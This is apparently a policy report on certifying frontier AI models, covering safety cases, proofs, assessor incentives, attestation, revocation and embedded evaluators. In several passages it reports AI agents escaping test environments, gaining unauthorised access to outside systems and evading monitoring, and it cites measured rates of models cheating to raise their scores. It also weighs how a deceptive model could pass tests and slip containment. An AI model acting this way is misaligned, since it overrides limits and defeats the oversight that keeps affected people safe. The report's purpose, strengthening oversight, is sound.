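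For the last claim, Alder has to show that its defences won't all fail together. Suppose the model's good behaviour, its containment and the monitoring each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But a skilled model that had learned to hide its intentions could pass the behaviour tests, escape containment and evade the monitoring. If there is one chance in 200 that the model can do this, the risk is about 5,000 times higher than one in a million. No current evaluation can measure that probability with much confidence.

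A safety case can't make up for poor evidence, but it shows an assessor where the evidence is poor. *Declare and Justify* recommends that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, which would force Alder to explain why it thinks its defences are independent. A company writing an argument for safety may look for reasons to believe it, so an assessor should assign somebody to attack the case. Thezvi doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out fully would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

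### Proof and guaranteed safe AI

A proof would remove the need to guess about untested inputs. Researchers have proved that a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions has certain properties in every situation within stated limits. According to Levy and Perl, such methods require complete access to the network and become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. Frontier models are vastly larger. A more basic problem is that nobody has written a mathematical definition of "doesn't help build a weapon" that a computer could check against every possible conversation.

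*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving claims about an AI system's effects instead of its internal workings. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes.

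For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would contain equations for how power flows when a switch opens. The specification might forbid any line from carrying more than its limit. The verifier would have to prove that the system's decisions never overload a line. Finding that proof could be very hard, but checking it would be much easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. An assessor wouldn't have to trust Alder, or even the AI system that found the proof.

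The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to vet the actions of other AI systems in particular fields, such as managing a power grid. If this succeeded, it would lead to a certificate for a defined use, but it would not show that a general-purpose chatbot was safe for everything its customers might do with it.

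Critics object that the proof can be valid even if the world model is wrong. Engineers understand power lines well, but the grid also depends on storms and on tired repair crews. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what millions of strangers might do with an answer. If the proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the certificate can't justify much more than 99% confidence. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2024, calling a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible".

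Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and use worst-case assumptions where knowledge is poor. That works when caution has little downside, as when a power grid keeps some spare capacity. It works badly for a chatbot, because worst-case assumptions about every user would rule out most useful answers. Proof is more likely to work for the software that surrounds a model, such as the program that controls its network access, because that software is much smaller and its rules are easier to write down.

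### Claims an assessor could certify now

No available method could support a certificate that a frontier model is safe in general. An assessor could honestly certify narrower claims if each one named the model version, the safeguards in use and the test conditions.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests of a stated kind | About 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and a judge checked against experts | New methods of attack |
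| The model cheats on less than a stated share of a defined set of tasks | Many different tasks, with a rule for cheating fixed beforehand | Other tasks, and cheating that the testers miss |
| The computers used for training have no route to the live internet | Inspection of the network and repeated attempts to escape | Later changes, and flaws the inspectors miss |
| A small model can't complete a set of cyberattacks | Tests by skilled people with good tools and enough time | Better tools that appear later |

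Some outside organisations already measure things of this sort. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1. The index tests whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when the user tries common tricks. A model therefore can't score well by refusing everything.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often models cheat to get a higher score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. A gap that large is good evidence that Gemini cheats more than Astra in such situations, but much weaker evidence for a certificate. Even a model that behaved perfectly in 25 independently chosen scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Gray Swan would need about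 300 different scenarios to bring that limit down to 1%.

A law could require several narrow certificates and bar the release of any model that failed one. That would catch an update like GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would stop Alder from halving its tests because of a rumour about Birch. But the regulator still wouldn't know how likely a model that passed was to cause a catastrophe, and somebody with public authority would have to decide whether to allow its release without that measurement.

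## Should the certificate cover release, internal use or training?

A regulator that rules only on releases has no control over a model while its developer is still building it. In 2026 several models broke into other people's systems at that stage.

### Harm before release

A release certificate would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* calls this an experiment.

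A release certificate also would not have applied to the tests from which Anthropic's models reached real organisations. Even if one of those models had held a certificate, the assessor would have examined the version sold to customers, not a test environment that somebody later misconfigured.

On September 23 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Fladgate lists this among escapes from test environments. If that is right, a release certificate would again have been irrelevant, because it would have applied only if a customer had been running a released model. The same is true of the incidents involving US federal agencies that OpenAI disclosed a few days later.

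Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. The incidents ranged from agents evading monitoring to agents writing their own prompts, so the total doesn't measure how much harm the agents did.

A release certificate could still have had an indirect effect, because a developer would take more care with its test networks if an assessor could refuse it a certificate when its agents kept escaping. But the threat of refusal is weaker while a company keeps a model to itself. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. A rule that applied only from general release would have left those four months to Anthropic's own judgement.

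### Before training, before internal use or before release

Suppose Alder starts training a model in January, lets its engineers use it in May and sells it in July. A regulator could require a certificate at any of these points.

Only a check in January could prevent harm during training, but there would be no finished model to test. The assessor could inspect Alder's network and its protection against theft, and read a safety case for the training run, but would have to guess what the model would be able to do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think any attempt to regulate models case by case will fail because of this kind of ignorance. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. That is a good objection to a certificate that declares a future model safe, but a much weaker one to a certificate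 that the training computers have no route to the internet, because an inspector can check that without predicting the model's abilities.

A mistaken refusal in January would deprive Alder of a model that might have been harmless. The law would also have to define when training starts, because developers restart failed runs from saved copies and retrain finished models for new tasks. Requiring a certificate for every restart would leave assessors little time for other work, but exempting all restarts would let Alder present its next model as a continuation of the last one.

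By May the assessor would have a model to examine, and Alder could still confine it to a few people. But testing a model means using it, and several of the incidents in 2026 happened during tests. A rule that only required more tests before internal use could therefore cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The assessor would have to approve the containment before testing began, then review the results before letting Alder's engineers use the model in their daily work. Until then, the engineers would go without their best tool. The rule would also be hard to enforce because Alder might be able to hide what its staff run overnight, unlike a public launch.

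A check in July is the easiest to enforce and can use the most evidence, including the finished safeguards and perhaps two months of records from Alder's own staff. It is well timed for assessing whether strangers could misuse the model, but too late for deciding whether the model should help write its successor, because that work began in May.

Moving a single certificate from July to January would therefore give up most of the evidence about misuse. Alder would do better to have its containment inspected before training, its model tested before wider internal use, and its safeguards tested before release. That means three reviews, though the later ones could reuse much of the earlier work.

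### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. In his November 30 essay, he proposed extending that power to training and internal use. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a frontier developer would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would need to follow a clear procedure to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

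Regulators could also hold back a model that reaches a set level of capability if its developer's safety measures have not kept up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't propose specific levels.

He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He objects to models building their successors without human intervention or understanding, but not to routine help such as writing code to filter data. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a significantly more capable model could not be used to improve future frontier models but could still do safety research. Alder's researchers would have those weeks to learn how the new model behaved before relying on it to design the next one.

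The waiting period would end automatically unless an agency extended it, even if Alder had proved nothing, so it is not a certificate. Under a certification rule, the wait would end only when an assessor had found the model fit to work on its successor.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research greater capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even this delay is enough to stop a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so it can evidently do some of its work without its newest system.

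Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, called even the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei recommends requiring by law "too fast", Common Dreams reports. Yoon thinks AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan. The mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, Anthropic's own offer of a 14-day wait for each generation would postpone that by only 84 days. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for Amodei's recommended waits, close to the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September. Both figures assume that nothing else improves during the waits, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

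Outsiders would also have trouble confirming that a company had waited. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run it has postponed to January. The blog accepts that a delay probably happened, because Anthropic described one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The two-week rule is harder to verify because the company itself decides what counts as safety research. If Alder used its new model to find a way of making AI follow instructions more reliably, the result could make the next model both safer and more capable, and Alder would have an incentive to call the work safety research.

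thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law could describe one that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its own use. Under that policy, Anthropic promises reports on the risks of training its models as well as deploying them. Such a report is useful to an assessor, but it can't replace one, since the company both writes it and decides what to do about it.

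### Fitting a review between releases

How much a review or waiting period would slow developers depends on how often they produce new models. OpenAI released models on February 5, March 5, April 23, July 9 and September 3, 2026. The gaps were 28, 49, 77 and 56 days, averaging 52.5. A 30-day review would have fit into every gap except the first, which it would have overrun by two days, while a 90-day review would have been longer than all of them.

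OpenAI could have released models at the same pace under a 90-day review, each 90 days later, because the reviews could overlap. The assessor would usually have had one or two models under review, and would have needed enough staff to review two at once. By the time a typical model went on sale, its successor would have been finished for more than five weeks.

A wait before internal use could delay later models, because each model may help build the next. Suppose Alder takes 52 days to build a model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 66 days, and a 90-day wait to 142. The true delay would be shorter, because Alder's engineers could keep using the older model in the meantime. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, which might exclude some of OpenAI's five. Even so, a 90-day wait before internal use could slow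 the race much more than a 90-day review before release.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The law could also reach training and internal use by placing continuing duties on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules written for each one.

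They mainly criticize the rule that covers a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing. Shortly after California's governor vetoed such a bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Models like these also do better with more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

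The computing used in training is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the operations used to generate artificial training data, or those wasted on a failed experiment. Suppose Alder uses its largest model to find a design that lets it train the next one with a tenth of the computing. The next model might then fall below the threshold despite being more capable. A legislature could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

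A rule for companies also covers dangers that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a valuable training method. Alder would have the same duties in January as in July, so it would gain nothing by arguing about when training had started.

A spending threshold could miss a small company that used cheap new methods to build a dangerous model. A large company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries unless the law counted them together. A hospital would also learn little from a company's approval about the particular model it was buying. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address which companies the law should cover, and deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. A legislature could use spending to choose the companies and still require a certificate for each of their models.

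Anthropic's June framework would apply only to companies that exceed both a threshold for revenue or research spending and a computing threshold, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* puts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Because companies must exceed both, the problems of counting computing remain. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on capability.

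### Three certificates for a changing system

An AI system will keep changing after the assessor examines it, whether the certificate covers release, internal use or training. American aviation regulators deal with this problem by issuing three certificates. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. A production certificate lets a manufacturer build copies of that design. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft and stays valid only while the owner maintains that aircraft properly.

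The closest thing to a design in an AI system is the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds. Alder's second certificate would cover the software that serves the model to customers, including its filters, its standing instructions and the tools it may use. The third would cover a particular use, such as a hospital letting the model suggest medicine doses. If Alder replaced a filter, the assessor would re-examine the serving software without repeating every test of the weights. If the hospital wanted the model to order medicines by itself, only the hospital's certificate would need to change.

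The comparison is imperfect. A factory can build a good design badly, whereas a computer can copy weights exactly, so the second certificate would cover settings rather than workmanship. Engineers can often confine a change to one part of an aircraft, but a small change to a model's weights may alter its behaviour in unrelated areas, which makes it risky to retest only the behaviour Alder meant to change. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for each to have its own certificate, so the law would have to reserve the third kind for dangerous uses.

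*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a permission of this third kind. It would apply to a combination of model, data, permitted actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and intended use, in a given jurisdiction. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures and approve it only if each score reached a set minimum. One of the measures is risk, so a higher score would have to mean lower risk. A more serious problem is that another measure is alignment, and no assessor yet has a test for it good enough to justify a precise score.

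### Fingerprints, attestation and revocation

A certificate has little use if Alder can secretly run a model other than the one the assessor examined. Most of the tools to prevent this already exist, but companies built them for other purposes.

| Tool | Existing products | Only proposed for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Software publishers use them to verify downloads | A public register of certified weights |
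| Signed certificate | Websites and apps carry them | A signed certificate as a legal condition of use |
| Attestation | Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that support it | Checks by a regulator on a developer's servers |
| Monitoring | AI developers screen requests and keep logs | Automatic alerts to an outside assessor |
| Re-examination triggers | Aviation rules cover changes to an aircraft | Agreed triggers for a new examination of a model |
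| Revocation | Web browsers can reject withdrawn website certificates | Servers that refuse to run a model without a valid certificate |

The assessor would first compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. The standard formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single parameter produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same number. The assessor would also fingerprint the filters and the serving software.

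It would then write a certificate listing these fingerprints, the standard it applied, any conditions and an expiry date. Saparning would add a fingerprint of the whole file of evidence, which would reveal any later change to a test result. The assessor would sign the certificate with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key.

In a process called attestation, the processor in each of Alder's servers would measure the software as it loaded at startup, and that software would measure the weights. The processor would sign the results with a key that its manufacturer had built in. A hospital's computer could compare the results with the certificate and refuse to send patient records if they didn't match.

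Attestation works less well for enforcing a wait before internal use. Alder could prove that one server was running an old model without proving anything about its other servers. To confirm that no engineer was using the new model to design its successor, an inspector would have to account for every machine that could run the new model. The inspector would also have to trust the hardware. Researchers with physical access to such processors have extracted their secret keys, and Alder has the same access to any machine it owns.

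Once the model was in use, it would be monitored for failures that the assessor had missed. A fingerprint doesn't change when criminals find a new way around the safeguards, so the assessor would also need reports of serious incidents and of how often the filters caught harmful requests.

The certificate should list what would trigger a new examination, including new weights, new tools, the removal of a filter and a serious incident. If Alder updates its model every week, a full examination each time would be impossible, so the assessor could approve a short set of tests for small updates and keep the full examination for larger ones. But somebody would have to decide which updates were small, because a fingerprint shows only that something has changed, not how much. A model that learned continuously would have a new fingerprint each time it learned something. An assessor could certify limits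 on how such a model learns, but would then be vouching for versions that nobody had tested.

If the model turned out to be dangerous, the assessor would publish a signed revocation notice, and customers' computers would stop connecting to the model, provided the customers checked for notices. A stricter design would give the model a permit that expired every day, and its servers would shut it down unless the assessor renewed the permit. Alder could not then ignore a revocation, but a technical fault at the assessor could cut off a hospital, so the most important users would need a grace period. OpenAI's kill switch did not work in September, so an assessor should see Alder's switch stop the model before signing the certificate.

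## Can assessors be independent and numerous enough?

An assessor who refuses Alder a certificate may lose Alder's business. Suppose the assessor earns $5 million a year from Alder and expects to keep the work for five years. A refusal puts $25 million at risk. Approving a bad model hurts the assessor only if the model later fails, investigators trace the failure to a careless assessment, and somebody punishes the assessor. If the chance of all that is one in 20, the punishment would have to exceed $500 million for refusal to be the more profitable choice. This incentive can matter even if nobody takes a bribe, because present tests leave plenty of doubt and an assessor can keep a client by settling each doubtful point in the client's favour.

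### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to weaken this conflict comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant traditionally chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

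Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 233 were chosen at random to move to a new system. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of particulate readings exceeded the legal limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better incentives, not just better auditors, explain the change. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

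The experiment changed selection, payment and rechecking together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An AI regulator could copy the changes to selection and payment fairly easily. Even a lottery among three qualified assessors would stop Alder from rewarding the most lenient one. Rechecking is harder. Two honest engineers who test the same chimney a week apart should get similar numbers, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored cheating. A second assessor's disagreement therefore wouldn't prove that the first was lax. Rechecks would work better for narrow claims, such as how often a model answers a stated kind of harmful request.

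### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration lets selected employees of an aircraft manufacturer check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing employees. Their work eventually included MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command.

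Boeing first designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld a simulator result in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

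Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022. The House investigators also found a 2016 company survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

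Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including changes to safety-critical systems. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies can be fined for interfering with these employees. Before the agency delegates work on critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules helped, but an expert panel created by the Act found in 2024 that Boeing managers could still retaliate against these employees through pay decisions.

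An outside AI assessor would start from a better position than a Boeing employee. But the FAA had a veto and decades of experience, and it still approved software whose final form some of its own officials didn't understand. Alder could mislead an assessor in the same way by giving its model a new tool after the review had ended. A duty to disclose changes therefore matters as much for AI as for aircraft. Learning from disasters would be harder with AI than in aviation. Flight recorder data led investigators to suspect MCAS within weeks of the first crash, but police might never connect a cyberattack with the model the attackers used to plan it.

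### How many people could do the work

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Sexton considers the $15 million budget too small. It would pay for 50 specialists at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

The centre gets some of its tests from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The set is the first product of a partnership with Scale AI that began in February 2025. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale that year. Writing a test is different from judging Meta's models, but the FRONTIER Act would forbid Meta to hire a compliance auditor in which it held such a stake.

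Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But it has no legal right to examine a model and depends on invitations of the kind Anthropic withheld for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Private assessors with experience inside frontier developers are scarce. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, or 24 person-months, to find out whether its models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI releases about seven models a year, so repeating this for each model would occupy 14 people full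 time. Six developers with the same release schedule would need 84 people for this one kind of risk. Later reviews could reuse much of the earlier work, which would lower the estimate, but it also leaves out hacking and biological weapons, which need different specialists.

A certification regime could build up to this many assessors. Eighty-four specialists is far fewer people than a bank regulator employs, and developers could easily afford their salaries. The difficulty is that developers are also trying to hire these specialists.

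### Access and assurance levels

More assessors would help little if they saw only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Assessors can't learn that by questioning the model. They need to interview staff and examine internal records and versions of the model saved during training.

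The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, has tried to make such differences visible to the public. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), its founder, Miles Brundage, and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with limited access to private information. At level 2, auditors see more of the company and rely less on its own statements. Level 4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and it could support an international treaty. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

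The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so the same model could pass a level 1 audit and fail a level 4 audit. If certificates stated the level, a hospital could see how thoroughly a model had been audited. A regulator could also require a higher level for a more dangerous model, though it would first need methods for reaching the top levels.

Developers had given outsiders some internal access before the autumn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

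### The embedded evaluators promised in September

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. Anthropic also normally withholds the design of its models, because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

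METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot when they have deep access. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks less independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

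OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may question only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

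Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce is taking no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a weakness because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

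In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. He also questions whether Goodfire's part is an assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks it resembles contract work.

Assessors with formal access still depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, assessors can't easily measure what those employees leave out, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

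The teams are also small for the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects such a team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. None of the announced terms lets an assessor hold back a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

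### Whether scarce assessors would protect incumbents

Critics of licensing worry that a shortage of assessors could have the same effect as a ban. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X compares it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months and a rejected engineer never learns why.

A small shortage of assessors can create a backlog. If assessors can complete 10 reviews a year and developers submit 12 models, six models will be waiting after three years, and reviewing them will take more than seven months. An established developer can keep selling its last certified model while it waits, but a new company has nothing to sell and may lose its investors.

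Fees would also burden smaller developers more. A $10 million assessment would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. Established companies could gain influence over the standard, because assessors train at those companies and may come to treat familiar methods as the only responsible ones. A challenger with a safer but unusual design might then have to wait for an assessor who understood it.

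These objections have limited force against the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because only the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier and the verifier couldn't block a release. Under certified deployment, by contrast, a long queue for assessment would keep models off the market. If the market for assessment were badly designed, assessors could even be lenient with existing clients while making newcomers wait.

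### Remedies and the bills that contain them

The July bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives includes several protections, but it leaves the choice of assessor with the developer.

| Remedy | What the July text of the FRONTIER Act provides |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None. Each developer chooses its auditor and verifier |
| Central payment | None. A compliance auditor's fee can't depend on its findings |
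| Rechecking | The under secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings |
| Accreditation | A licence for verifiers; compliance auditors need only show competence |
| Appeal | A hearing and court review for emergency orders, but no appeal to a second verifier |
| Deadlines | Verifiers report at least every six months, with no time limit for accepting a new client |
| Liability | Verifiers are immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe |
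| Market review | A yearly report by the Government Accountability Office |

Other proposals include some items from the same list. California's AB 1405 has a register of auditors, Anthropic's draft provides for a court hearing, and one House bill sets a review deadline after which the developer may deploy. Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act would especially need random assignment and appeals because it combines private assessors with required approval.

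Assigning assessors at random would do most to change the calculation at the start of this section. If Alder can't choose its next assessor, a refusal no longer costs the current one $25 million in future fees, and a modest penalty may be enough to deter carelessness. Each specialism would need its own lottery, so that a biologist wasn't assigned to inspect a computer network. If there were very few assessors, the lottery would also need a rule against drawing the same one every time.

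Central payment could also ease the burden on newcomers. If the regulator raised the money through a levy proportional to revenue, the $50 million company would pay a hundredth of what the $5 billion company paid. The levy could also fund training for new assessors before the certificate became compulsory.

A developer could appeal a refusal to a second assessor, drawn by lot, and the public agency would decide if the two assessors disagreed. Written reasons for the first refusal would let the second assessor start from the disputed point. Automatic approval when a review misses its deadline would protect developers from an idle agency, but it would also reward developers that flood a busy agency with paperwork. If a review is late, the developer could instead be allowed to release the model only to a limited group of trusted customers, which would give a new company some income.

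Full liability would probably drive all assessors out of the market, since no small non-profit could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. The FRONTIER Act goes to the other extreme and gives assessors near-total immunity. A legislature could instead make them liable for negligence, cap that liability at a few years' fees, and require insurance for that amount, with the loss of their licence remaining the more serious penalty.

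The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would count the licensed verifiers and examine their capacity and independence, and any barriers to entry. Amuse on X calls this useful but late, because a few firms could divide the market before the first report arrives. It proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and that developers be able to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Publishing waiting times would cost little and would show Congress whether there were enough assessors before it made their approval compulsory.

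## Can one country's regime survive foreign rivals and open-weight models?

A country can hold back only the developers its law reaches, even if it has plenty of honest assessors. Critics therefore object that if only one country required certification, it would lose its lead without becoming safer. While Alder waited for its certificate, they argue, a foreign developer would overtake it, and anyone who wanted a model like Alder's could soon download an uncertified one.

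This objection assumes that rivals are close behind, that they would not accept similar rules, and that certification takes long enough to matter. Each assumption needs a separate answer. A 90-day review matters much less if the nearest rival is two years behind or must wait for its own review.

### How far behind the rivals are

The claim that rivals are close is largely true. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025.

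Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so these figures are also a rough guide to how far China trails. China's closed models don't seem to be ahead of its open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on Epoch's index, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152 three weeks later. A company could still have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

Hacking ability may spread more slowly than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, where a model has to plan a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The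 institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own index of cyber ability and put the lag at six to seven months.

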